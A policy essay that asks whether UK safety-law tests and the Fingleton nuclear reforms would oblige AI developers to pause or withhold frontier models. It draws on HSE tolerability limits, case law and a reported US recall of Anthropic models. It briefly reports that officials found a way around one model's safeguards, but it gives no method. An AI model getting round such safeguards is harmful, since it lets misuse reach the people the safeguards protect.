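Fingleton proposed changing the law instead of waiting for a court to do it. Before its interim report in August 2025, many people had told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce that the way the industry applied "reasonably practicable" should be reviewed. Fingleton's final report added that other countries do not use the idea of gross disproportion, and that the International Commission on Radiological Protection refers only to "proportionate" decisions.

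Under Recommendation 8, new regulations would ask whether a measure is proportionate to the risk, and no longer whether it is grossly disproportionate. The answer would depend on six considerations:

- (a) the nature of the hazard
- (b) how likely it is
- (c) how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- (d) the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- (e) any relevant policy guidance from the government or the regulator
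- (f) whether the measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place", which includes preventing it only to a particular extent or in a particular way

Limb (f) is almost a copy of section 1 of the Compensation Act, but it would do more. Under the 2006 Act a court "may" consider the desirable activity, while under Recommendation 8 proportionality "shall be established by reference to" all six considerations. A judge applies the 2006 Act after an injury, whereas a company would apply limb (f) to its own activity in advance, and an inspector would then have to decide whether to challenge the result. Limb (f) would also apply in criminal cases, to which Parliament did not extend section 1.

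Neither text defines "desirable" or explains how much weight the activity should get. Judges have managed without a definition under the 2006 Act, but they have had the advantage of hearing both sides.

Burges Salmon had a large part in the drafting. According to Nail, the test in Recommendation 8 is "substantively identical" to one the firm proposed in its submission. Firms are entitled to respond to a call for evidence, and a test that copies an existing statute is little cause for suspicion. But Fingleton did not cite individual submissions, so readers of his report would not know where the wording came from.

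### Progress since the government accepted it

The chancellor accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget. The UK government published its full response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the following March. Minhinick points out in another Burges Salmon note, also titled *Building our nuclear nation*, that accepting the recommendations in principle did not mean carrying out every one exactly as written.

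On Recommendation 8, for example, the government promised regulations "having regard to" Fingleton's suggestions, which leaves it free to drop limb (f). It also said that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and that it would supply a definition, whereas Fingleton wanted to abolish the phrase.

In its response, the government also promised that no option it chose would reduce protection for workers or the public. This is hard to reconcile with limb (f), which has no legal effect unless it sometimes lets a company refuse a measure that the law requires today, and whenever it does, somebody loses some protection. The government might answer that nuclear companies already do more than the law requires, so a clearer definition could cut costs without lowering the legal minimum. That is possible, but it supports explaining the existing test rather than adding a new consideration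 to it.

The government planned to consult in summer 2026 and finish the changes by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a consultation or draft regulations on gross disproportion. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the industry's safety regulator, held a separate consultation between July and September on its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases. ONR expects to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Those principles are guidance and cannot change the test in the Act.

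The wider programme is also behind schedule. In September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. That probably refers to a separate panel on tolerable risk, which was due to report in June under Recommendation 6, and not to Recommendation 8. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still aimed to finish its reforms by the end of 2027.

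Whether Recommendation 8 would apply to AI depends on how the government drafts it. Fingleton wanted to define proportionality in the 1974 Act, named HSE as one of the bodies responsible, and asked for HSE's general guidance on risk to change. Nail expected important effects "well beyond the nuclear industry". The government, however, has described the change as helping employers in the nuclear industry. It plans to use section 15 of the Act, which allows regulations to modify the general duties for a particular class of case, so it could limit the change to nuclear sites, and this now looks more likely. If it does, AI developers would gain nothing directly, although their lawyers could cite the nuclear regulations as a model.

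The government also intends to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth when carrying out its functions. This would bring society's gains from nuclear power into the regulator's decisions even if the company's legal duty stayed the same. A future AI regulator could receive similar powers, and ministers might find that easier than rewriting a test that applies to every employer.

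### What limb (f) would do to a paused model

Suppose the government applied Recommendation 8 to everyone, and an AI developer had to decide whether to pause a dangerous model. The developer's lost revenue would come under limb (d), much as it does now. Work that the pause prevented other people from doing would come under limb (f), because that limb refers to "a desirable activity" without requiring that the activity be the duty holder's own. University research into a cancer drug would seem to qualify.

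Counting society's losses would correct one of the odder results of the duty-holder rule, which gives the profitable advertising model more protection from a pause than the free model used for malaria research. Under limb (f), the loss of the malaria research would count even though nobody pays for it.

How much limb (f) helped would depend on the kind of pause. Withholding a model indefinitely could prevent some activities "at all". A restricted release might prevent them "to a particular extent", since only some hospitals would have access. A delay is harder to classify. An inspector could say that it postpones research rather than preventing it. The developer could reply that it still prevents research to some extent, because less happens this year than otherwise would. Neither the 2006 Act nor Recommendation 8 resolves this.

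The developer's argument would probably be weakest for a delay in training. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists, so it would be difficult to identify the activities that the delay prevents. The developer would still have the burden of proof, and general forecasts about AI and medicine would not show that a particular laboratory needed this particular model.

The laboratory might be able to do the same work with a competitor's model or the developer's previous one, in which case the pause would not prevent the activity. The loss would be the difference between the new model and the best available substitute, which could be small for many users. Limb (f) would therefore help a developer little if its new model were only slightly better than its rivals' models, and a lot if it were far ahead, though a model that far ahead might well be more dangerous too.

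Even a strong claim under limb (f) would be only one of six considerations. Limbs (a) to (c) all concern the hazard, and if a model could plausibly help someone start a pandemic, the number of people affected could outweigh the loss of almost any research programme. Limb (f) would matter more for moderate risks, such as a model that somewhat increases the number of successful frauds. For those risks, removing the gross disproportion test would matter at least as much as adding limb (f), because a developer could then refuse a pause whose costs only modestly exceeded its benefits.

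Limb (f) is narrower than the economic argument for it because it counts only what a measure prevents, while economists would count every cost to a third party, including minor inconvenience. A million customers who each lost £14 worth of convenience might not qualify. However, the phrase "in a particular way" is flexible. Running a train slowly prevents the operator from running it fast, and a lawyer could argue that a filter on a chatbot prevents people from using it freely. If courts accepted such arguments, most of the inconvenience that regulators now exclude would count.

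The draft could also create a new imbalance. Limb (f) counts the useful work that a safety measure would prevent. Limb (c) counts harm to individuals, and it isn't clear whether that includes the useful work that an accident would prevent. If a badly secured model enabled an attack that shut down hospitals' computers for a month, the cancelled research should count just as much as research delayed by a pause. To be fair, Recommendation 8 would need to make this explicit.

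### The critics and the reply to them

The strongest criticism of the nuclear reforms is that the government never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster ways of producing electricity. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, argue this in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They also say that the government relies on assumption instead of evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there are any trade-offs. They suggest that part of the motive is military, since maintaining Britain's ability to build submarines costs over £5 billion a year.

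The military point has no obvious equivalent for AI, but the point about alternatives applies directly. Delaying a reactor loses only part of the value of its electricity, because wind farms or gas plants could supply some of it. Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so he was not trying to make that comparison. A developer applying limb (f) would be similarly tempted to take the value of its own model as given.

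Before Fingleton finished, campaign groups made a related complaint in *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025). They said the taskforce had claimed in its interim report to have evidence for its views but presented none. The final report contained case studies, though Fingleton left out direct references to the evidence behind them, partly to encourage people to speak openly. That is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases are typical.

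39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) makes a more legal objection. The barristers' chambers accepts that the current system causes uncertainty and delay, but is concerned that treating caution as inefficiency changes the baseline for judging what is proportionate. British nuclear law has traditionally been based on the assumption that a potentially catastrophic activity calls for caution. If regulators instead start by assuming that the activity should go ahead, they could accept more risk as "proportionate".

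Reformers can reasonably reply that Stirling and Johnstone have shown only that a calculation of forgone benefits should allow for substitutes, not that the benefits should count as zero, as they do under the duty-holder rule. A developer could overstate the medical value of its model, but a regulator could demand evidence and reject the claim if the developer provided none. Regulators already do this with estimates of risk, which are often just as uncertain.

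The baseline objection is harder to answer if reformers drop gross disproportion. Under a bare proportionality test, an error in estimating either side could change the decision, and estimates for frontier AI are poor on both sides. But reformers can keep the margin. With a factor of 10, the developer in the six-month example could refuse only if everyone's losses exceeded £1 billion. This test would count patients' losses and still favour safety when the numbers were close.

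It would not settle who decides which activities are desirable. Limb (e) partly solves this, because a minister could issue guidance that, for example, medical research deserves more weight than entertainment. The developer would still have to estimate how much research its pause would prevent.

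## The view that benefits belong to a separate public decision

On the third view, a public body first decides whether a model's benefits are worth its risk, and sets a limit on the risk that anyone may impose. A developer whose model stays within the limit must still reduce the risk as far as the reasonable practicability test requires, but it counts only its own costs, so it never has to estimate the forgone benefits. Even if a model's value to patients settled the public body's decision, it would not affect how far the developer must reduce the risk.

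This is a better defence of the regulators' rule than any ORR gave in 2008. A company can leave the public's benefits out of its calculation if somebody with a public mandate has already weighed them. That has happened for nuclear power, but probably not for frontier AI.

### How benefits make a risk tolerable

In 1987, after an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations is tolerable. HSE did so in 1988. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all industries.

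HSE calls a risk tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it "so as to secure certain benefits", confident that the risk is worth taking and under proper control. Some people may still object to it. HSE sorts risks into three regions:

- **Unacceptable.** HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
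- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, and expect the duty holder to keep it as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is insignificant or well controlled. The legal duty still applies, but HSE would not usually press for more.

The benefits HSE has in mind include jobs, cheaper production, personal convenience, and supplies of electricity, food and water. The middle region exists because of these benefits. Cost-benefit analysis normally applies only to options within that region. Fingleton adds that, in practice, people have applied a disproportion factor of 10 to a proposed nuclear installation at the top of the region and a factor of 1 at the bottom.

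HSE doesn't claim to decide whether an activity should happen at all. It considered what safeguards nuclear power stations should have and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

One of HSE's examples shows why a company shouldn't do that weighing. If a railway raises its fares, some passengers may switch to driving, which is more dangerous. HSE would not expect the railway to take this into account, because it controls only the fare and cannot work out the overall effect on risk. HSE thinks it "quite proper for Government" to consider it.

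Fingleton quotes those words to support a much larger claim. He calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could produce about 12 terawatt hours a year and prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas, which also affects people's health. Regulators cannot take this into account in individual decisions, but he thinks the government should when it decides how much nuclear risk is tolerable. HSE was writing about train fares, but Fingleton's extension of its point is reasonable. An AI developer is in much the same position as the railway, because it controls access to its model but not whether a hospital uses the model well or a drug passes its trials.

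HSE's own document separates the roles of companies and public bodies less clearly. Its list of costs for assessing a possible new regulation includes lost convenience and reduced choice for consumers, "for example if a product or process is banned". This fits the third view, because it lets a public body count losses that a company must ignore. But an appendix to the same document limits the costs of a regulatory option to those that duty holders unavoidably incur, and HSE doesn't reconcile the two passages.

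### The upper limit and its exceptions

HSE sets an upper limit on risk because, under a pure comparison of costs and benefits, a valuable enough product could justify almost any danger to the people near it. HSE believes society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because harm is too likely or because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". In the upper region, it therefore starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

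It has quantified the boundaries only for risks of death. The last row of the table comes from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the draft that the nuclear regulator consulted on over the summer.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Low enough for regulators not to press below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
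| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| A single accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure |
| Radiation from accidents at a nuclear site killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

The limit for 50 deaths has a political origin. HSE based it on a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements.

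Above these limits, a developer could not defend its model by showing that a pause would cost too much or that many patients were waiting for a treatment. But HSE allows exceptions. It provides for "exceptional reasons", which it does not define, and accepts that emergency services may run an otherwise intolerable risk for a short time while saving lives. It also says that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war, and that its figures are guidelines to apply with common sense.

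An ambulance is a weak analogy for a released model, though a developer might use it. Rescuers accept a brief danger, mostly to themselves, to help people who need it at that moment, whereas a released model may endanger strangers for years for the sake of treatments that may not arrive.

The "whatever the level of benefits" rule has also faced few hard cases. HSE says the limits on individual risk rarely constrain industries, because most do much better than the limits require. Society lost little from the few outright bans HSE describes. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, and another the most dangerous lead glazes for pottery. In both cases HSE points to accepted good practice in using alternatives. These examples don't show how firmly a government would enforce a limit against a product that had no substitute and that many people badly wanted.

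### When a nuclear plant exceeds the limit

ONR turns the upper limits into what it calls basic safety levels. Two of them are legal limits on radiation dose, 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public. The others are policy, and ONR says its risk framework has no legal status. Inspectors use the framework to decide where to concentrate and when to consider enforcement.

A new plant should meet all the levels. An older plant might exceed one because it follows earlier design standards or has deteriorated. The operator may then keep the plant running only by showing that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should also look for a clear plan to reduce the risk as quickly as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise ONR will consider shutting the plant down, or prohibiting or curtailing the activity.

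These conditions do not include the value of the plant's electricity. In practice, regulators have not always maintained this separation. Fingleton notes that they have occasionally used the word "trouble", from the *Edwards* formula, when judging whether a nuclear plant should continue to operate. He doesn't say which plants, or how much difference it made.

The concession to older plants would do little for a developer that had not yet released its AI model, because an unreleased model is more like a proposed reactor. It might help if testers found a new danger in a model that millions of people already used. The developer would then need to show that it had no quick way to reduce the danger, which would be difficult if it could switch off one function or return users to the previous version.

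The developer also could not rely on a promise that the danger would be brief. ONR accepts periods of heightened risk if the operator assesses and justifies them, but not if short duration is the only argument. It warns inspectors about operators who keep extending the period because they haven't finished the work. A developer that released a model a month before its safeguards were ready would similarly be asking to run a heightened risk while it finished its work.

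### Justification in radiation law

Radiation law has a more formal version of the first decision. The International Commission on Radiological Protection sets out three principles, which Fingleton summarises:

1. **Justification:** nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it produces a net benefit.
2. **Optimisation:** doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
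3. **Dose limitation:** no individual's dose may exceed the prescribed limits.

ONR treats the second principle, optimisation, as broadly equivalent to ALARP. The first principle, justification, covers whether the country needs a reactor, and a practice has to pass it before anyone asks how far to reduce the doses it causes.

In Britain, under regulations made in 2004, a minister first decides whether the economic, social or other benefits of a class of practice justify the harm it may do to health. The decision covers the whole class, such as generating electricity with a particular reactor design, so operators do not have to argue the case again for each site.

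Fingleton wants to abolish this step for new light-water reactors, the most common kind. He calls it "duplicative" because other, more effective regulatory stages already serve its purpose. The complaint is fair for a familiar technology that the government has already decided to support, since answering the same question twice may only add delay.

But the argument assumes that someone decides at one of the other stages whether the benefits exceed the harm. If the critics in Policy Brief are right that the government never compares nuclear power with its alternatives, abolishing justification would remove a point at which a minister must address net benefit, and the government would still not make the comparison.

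The case for abolition is also harder to apply to AI. A new light-water reactor does roughly what earlier ones did, but developers train a new frontier model because they expect it to have new abilities. A decision that earlier models were worth their risks is therefore little help in judging a model with new abilities in biology or hacking.

### Recommendation 6

Fingleton would also expand government's part in the first decision. In Recommendation 6, he asks the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, taking account of society's demand for what the sector produces. He argues that this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity, and that regulators have had to make it because ministers have not.

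Fingleton's best example concerns the lowest risks on the scale. HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. In the standard model of radiation harm, each sievert of dose carries a 5% chance of fatal cancer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year, which became ONR's benchmark for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural background radiation and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Fingleton thinks ONR's benchmark is far below what society would consider acceptable.

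He also wants ministers to direct ONR to treat any risk in the broadly acceptable region as already low enough, unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. This would almost eliminate the second stage for those risks.

The same benefits could be counted twice. If ministers allow more nuclear risk because the country needs the electricity, and the operator then cites the same electricity as a "desirable activity" under Recommendation 8, the benefit weakens protection at both stages. Fingleton doesn't address this. A government that adopted both recommendations would need to say at which stage the benefits count.

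The government's response was more cautious than the recommendation. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, an independent expert panel will review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework, which is a narrower task than redefining tolerable risk.

In a consultation paper dated 27 July, ONR (2026) said it would update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings. Meanwhile, it proposed raising the benchmark for people living near nuclear sites from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, and renaming such benchmarks "regulatory focus levels" so that nobody mistakes them for targets. The regulator therefore still makes most of the practical decisions about what is tolerable, even in the industry for which HSE invented the framework.

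### Who would set the limit for a frontier model?

The main early proposal for AI is in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The capability thresholds that developers already use do not directly set such a limit.

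Their proposal fits the two-stage structure well. They define risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, excluding benefits, and then treat benefits as a key consideration when deciding how much risk to accept. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define the thresholds, but also encourage companies to start experimenting with them.

Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, under this proposal risk thresholds would mostly be used indirectly, to set capability thresholds. Somebody first chooses the acceptable level of risk. Analysts then trace how a model could lead to the harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. The developer tests for those capabilities. The result is still rough, but it would at least connect a test score to a prior decision about acceptable harm.

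Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds help prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model will tend to give its benefits too much weight when comparing them with its dangers. In 2018 Google promised that where its AI posed a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues describe this as a very vague risk threshold. The promise also left Google to judge the value of its own products to the public.

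Koessler and colleagues leave open how far the cost of safety measures should affect the threshold, whereas HSE considers cost mostly in the tolerable region. The same cost would be counted twice if a public body relaxed the threshold because pauses are expensive and the developer then cited that expense to refuse a pause.

Applying existing risk limits to AI models would not work well. If every person in Britain faced HSE's maximum yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, about 7,000 people would die each year. A model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everybody would put each person exactly at that limit, so the individual limit alone would not rule it out. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more is 1 in 5,000 a year, so it would not rule out the model either, if read literally. HSE refers to techniques for adapting this second limit to other numbers of casualties, but warns that the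 limit may not suit hazards very different from industrial sites, such as burst dams and stadium crushes. ONR's level for 100 or more deaths would rule out the model, because the model's risk is ten times that level.

An AI limit would therefore have to cover society as a whole and become much stricter as the possible death toll rose. It would also need a rule for events whose likelihood is highly uncertain. HSE's procedure is to assume such events will happen and concentrate on their consequences. Applied strictly to AI, this procedure could put any model that could conceivably help cause a pandemic in the unacceptable region. Capability thresholds are a milder form of the same approach, because they depend on what a model can do and not on a precise estimate of how often people will misuse it.

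Little of this has become public policy. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, safeguards or other factors instead of estimates of risk. Britain still has not defined what level of risk from frontier AI is acceptable.

If Parliament wanted a separate public decision about benefits, it could follow radiation law and have ministers decide by class, since new models appear too often for an inquiry into each. Ministers could decide, for example, that models able to give substantial help with biological weapons have enough medical value to justify releasing them to vetted laboratories, but not to everyone.

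### If nobody makes the public decision

The obvious objection is that a company cannot leave the weighing of benefits to a public body that doesn't exist. Parliament weighed the benefits of nuclear power, but no equivalent body has weighed the benefits of a particular frontier model or has the power to stop one. If an inspector told a developer to leave patients out of its calculation, the developer could fairly object that nobody else would consider them. The test would readily require a pause of the free malaria model without anyone having considered its benefits to patients.

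Part of the reply is that the lack of a first-stage public decision currently helps developers more than it hurts them. A nuclear company needs a favourable decision and a licence before it can operate a reactor, but a British developer can release a model without asking permission and faces no upper limit on risk. Anyone who wants benefits counted because there is no public decision should accept that the limit on risk is missing for the same reason. Counting the benefits without adding the limit would correct only the omission that harms developers.

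A gap in public decision-making is also a poor reason to let the company with the most to gain decide. Ministers already weigh AI's benefits against safety when they make rules, as the business secretary did when he rejected compulsory testing. They could do the same for a class of models. Under Recommendation 6, ministers would tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation what nuclear risks to tolerate, and they could direct a future AI regulator in the same way.

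Leaving the benefits to a separate public decision does not help a patient in the meantime, and how much that matters depends on how long the model is held back. A delay of three months limits the loss and gives ministers time to reach a decision. If a developer withholds a model indefinitely and no public body ever considers it, the benefits are never counted. Until such a body exists, a developer could set out the expected public benefits in a document separate from its cost calculation and ask ministers to decide, though they would not be obliged to answer.

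## Whether withholding a model is a safety measure or the end of the activity

Most safety measures let the activity continue, as when a factory fits a guard to a machine and keeps running it. If a pause ends the activity, it is unclear whether the reasonable practicability test can require the pause, or whether the developer's lost income is the cost of a measure. All three views on whose losses count have this problem, because each depends on there being a measure with a cost to add up.

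### Shutdowns and the essence of a business

HSE counts the losses from a temporary shutdown as part of the sacrifice, but the firm has to keep them as low as it can, for instance by fitting a guard during planned maintenance. HSE accepts that a measure may be reasonably practicable during a maintenance shutdown even if it would not justify a separate shutdown.

HSE recognises a limit on its power to close an undertaking for good. When a firm proposes a design that leaves too much risk, HSE may reject its safety case, ask it to consider another design, or use enforcement powers to prevent further work. But if the firm could not achieve the "very essence or ethos of the business" without that design, HSE says it could not reject the design so as to stop the undertaking. It would have to ask how to make the design as safe as is reasonably practicable.

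On this reading, the test can make a business expensive to run and can rule out some ways of running it, but it can't close a business that has only one way to operate. HSE says this depends on the legal context and the circumstances, and expects such cases to be rare because most firms have several ways of achieving their purpose.

An AI developer would want to describe the essence of its business narrowly, as "offering the most capable model in the world to everyone", because only one design fits that description and any pause threatens the whole undertaking. Under a broader description, such as "selling AI services", it could still sell last year's model, a filtered model, or access for vetted customers only. HSE doesn't explain who chooses the description, but its remark about rarity only makes sense if inspectors generally use the broader one.

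HSE cites no case for this passage, but a 1996 ruling about a zoo, *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates*, fits it well. After tigers killed a keeper at feeding time, the company that ran the zoo appealed against a prohibition notice, an official order to stop a dangerous activity. The company wanted keepers to have social contact with the animals, while the code of practice required keepers to stay out of the enclosure. The company argued that the law had to allow for the peculiarities of its business. The court held that safety legislation could control how people did their work, but not what work they did.

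The line between a safety measure and the end of the activity is not very clear even for work with tigers. Going into the enclosure could be the work itself or just one way of looking after a tiger. Releasing a model without a filter is ambiguous in the same way.

### Whether the factory in *Latimer* should have closed

The best-known British case on closing a workplace is *Latimer v AEC Limited* (1953). On 31 August 1950, heavy rain flooded a 15-acre factory in Southall that employed about 4,000 people. The water mixed with an oily coolant and left a slippery film on the floor. Forty men cleaned up and spread all the sawdust the factory had, about three tons, but it didn't cover the whole floor. The night shift still came in. Mr Latimer slipped while loading a heavy barrel onto a trolley, and the barrel crushed his ankle.

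The trial judge awarded him £550. The judge found that the employer had taken every reasonable step to clean up, but thought it should then have closed the factory, or at least the dangerous part. The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed.

The Lords decided two points. The first was whether the employer had breached the Factories Act 1937, which required floors to be "properly maintained". They held that it had not, broadly because the duty concerned the condition of the floor and not something a flood had temporarily left on it. The section did not contain the words "reasonably practicable", so this part of the decision does not concern the test.

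The second point was negligence at common law, where Latimer had to prove that a reasonably careful employer would have closed. He failed, partly because nobody had suggested closure until the closing speeches, so there was no evidence of how much disruption it would have caused. Lord Porter added that the court could not tell whether a partial closure was possible, and listed "the importance of carrying on the work" as a consideration. He didn't say to whom the work must be important, so reformers can draw a little support from the phrase.

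Two of the judges, Lord Tucker and Lord Asquith, had also decided *Edwards* four years earlier. Lord Asquith thought the risk was too small to justify closing. Lord Tucker agreed that the evidence did not support it, but accepted that "such a drastic step may be required" if the danger to employees was grave enough.

So *Latimer* does not establish that an employer never has to stop work. It bears on reasonable practicability only indirectly, through Lord Mance's view in *Baker* that the criteria for the statutory test largely reflect those for ordinary negligence. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act today, the burden would instead be on the employer to prove that closing was not reasonably practicable, and the missing evidence about disruption would count against it. The employer might still win, given how small Lord Asquith thought the risk was.

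The case resembles an AI pause in that the employer had used up its sawdust and had no other safeguard to apply that night, so it could only carry on or stop. Lord Tucker did not conclude from this that stopping could never be required. However, the trial judge wanted the factory to close because of a flood, and nobody proposed that it stop making vehicle parts permanently.

### Stopping an activity by notice

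An inspector can stop a dangerous activity without relying on the reasonable practicability test. Under section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector may serve a prohibition notice if, in the inspector's opinion, an activity involves "a risk of serious personal injury". The notice must specify what creates the risk, and it bans the activity until someone fixes the problem. The ban can start immediately.

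Section 22 doesn't mention cost, and it doesn't require the inspector to find that the firm has broken the law. The risk alone is enough for a notice, though if the inspector does think the firm has broken the law, the notice must give reasons. The power also covers activities that are "likely to be carried on", so an inspector doesn't have to wait until a dangerous product is in use.

Cost can probably still affect the decision to issue a notice. HSE's enforcement guide, *Improvement and prohibition notices*, tells inspectors to use a standard model to help decide whether a notice is "a proportionate and effective response". A sensible inspector would presumably think harder before closing a hospital than before stopping one saw. But this discretion does not give the firm a right to carry on by proving gross disproportion.

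For a frontier model, the requirement of personal injury would matter more than cost. A model that helped people make biological weapons could meet it, but one that mostly helped them steal money probably could not. Whether section 22 covers releasing software to strangers, some of whom misuse it, is also untested. *Langridge* may restrict notices too, because the court drew its distinction in a dispute about one.

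The United States has already issued a comparable order, though under export controls rather than safety law. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

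Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, but that officials had told it about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that other companies' models could be made to do the same thing. The number of users concerns forgone benefits, which section 22 leaves out. The objection about other models is stronger under any safety test, because it suggests that the recall removed less risk than officials thought.

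The order ended much as a prohibition notice would. Anthropic added safeguards that blocked the technique in most cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic admitted the new filters might flag harmless requests more often.

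The episode also suggests that HSE's essence passage would be hard to use. Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks and kept selling the less powerful ones, so it could evidently run its business without those two.

### Whether an unreleased model has anything to lose

HSE starts its comparison of risk and sacrifice from "the present situation". A model that isn't on sale yet has no sales income, so an inspector could argue that delaying it costs the developer nothing, because the developer would only miss out on income it never had.

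If forgone benefits didn't count as costs because they are gains that never arrive, lost production wouldn't count either. Yet a factory that closes next week loses goods it hasn't made yet, and HSE counts that loss. The factory can usually prove its loss more easily than an AI developer can, because it has past sales and an order book, but that is a difference in evidence.

The argument also leaves out the other side of the comparison. Suppose a developer could release a finished model today and earn £20 million a month. If it spends three more months improving a filter, it will prevent expected harm worth £10 million. (Ignore the cost of the filter itself, and treat all the delayed sales as lost.)

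| Starting point | Cost of waiting three months | Harm prevented by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Release today | £60 million | £10 million |
| No release | £0 | £0 |

If the baseline is releasing the model today, waiting forgoes benefits worth six times the harm it prevents. That is below a disproportion factor of 10, so the developer must wait. If the baseline is not releasing the model, there is no ratio to calculate, because waiting forgoes no benefits and prevents no harm, since the public can't misuse a model it doesn't have.

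The cost and the harm have to come from the same row. Otherwise, an inspector could take the cost from the second row and the harm from the first, and demand a delay of any length to remove even the smallest risk. A developer doing the reverse could refuse every delay. Only the first row gives an answer, so the test counts delay as a loss, even though the developer is no poorer on the day it decides to wait.

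When a firm is still building an installation, HSE's rule is to start from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and ask whether the firm should do more. HSE doesn't start from the present situation because the cost of safety is then mixed up with the cost of construction. For an unreleased model, the starting point would be a release with the safeguards and testing that good practice requires.

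If the sacrifice is measured from good practice, some of the delay does not count. HSE does not let firms use cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective. If good practice included six weeks of outside testing, a developer could count only delay beyond those six weeks as a sacrifice. But frontier AI has little settled good practice. HSE also warns that even a universal industry practice may not be good enough, so developers could not set the starting point simply by all releasing quickly.

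A model can be useful to its developer before release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. A pause that stopped this internal use would take away a benefit the company already has. It would also remove some risk. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing internal use because it was worried about damage to its own systems.

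HSE, like ONR, makes some allowance for old plant, partly because adding safety equipment later costs more than designing it in. The same allowance could reward an AI developer for releasing early and fixing problems afterwards, but software is quicker to fix than plant. Anthropic, for example, took less than three weeks to change Fable 5's filters and get approval to restore it.

### A delay to finish a safeguard

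A delay to finish a safeguard is the kind of pause most like a factory shutdown. Anthropic announced in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

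On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. The new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had hoped from the start to release this level of capability once its safeguards were strong enough.

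Restricting access for nine weeks while engineers built the classifiers looks like a safety measure, and its cost could count under the test. HSE would expect the developer to shorten the delay where it could, perhaps by building the classifiers while it was still training the model. That would be like fitting a machine guard during planned maintenance.

Anthropic also shortened the delay by making the filters broader than it wanted. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model, although the filters as a whole affected fewer than 5% of sessions. A developer in this position can release now with a crude safeguard or later with a precise one. Under HSE's guidance, it should choose whichever leaves less risk, unless the extra cost is grossly disproportionate. A broad filter may well be safer as well as quicker, but it makes the model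 less useful to biologists.

Fable 5 was not Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't seem ever to have put Mythos Preview itself on general release, so someone could describe the same events as the permanent withholding of one model. But customers mostly pay for what a model can do, so it is more useful to describe the events as a nine-week delay to a kind of service.

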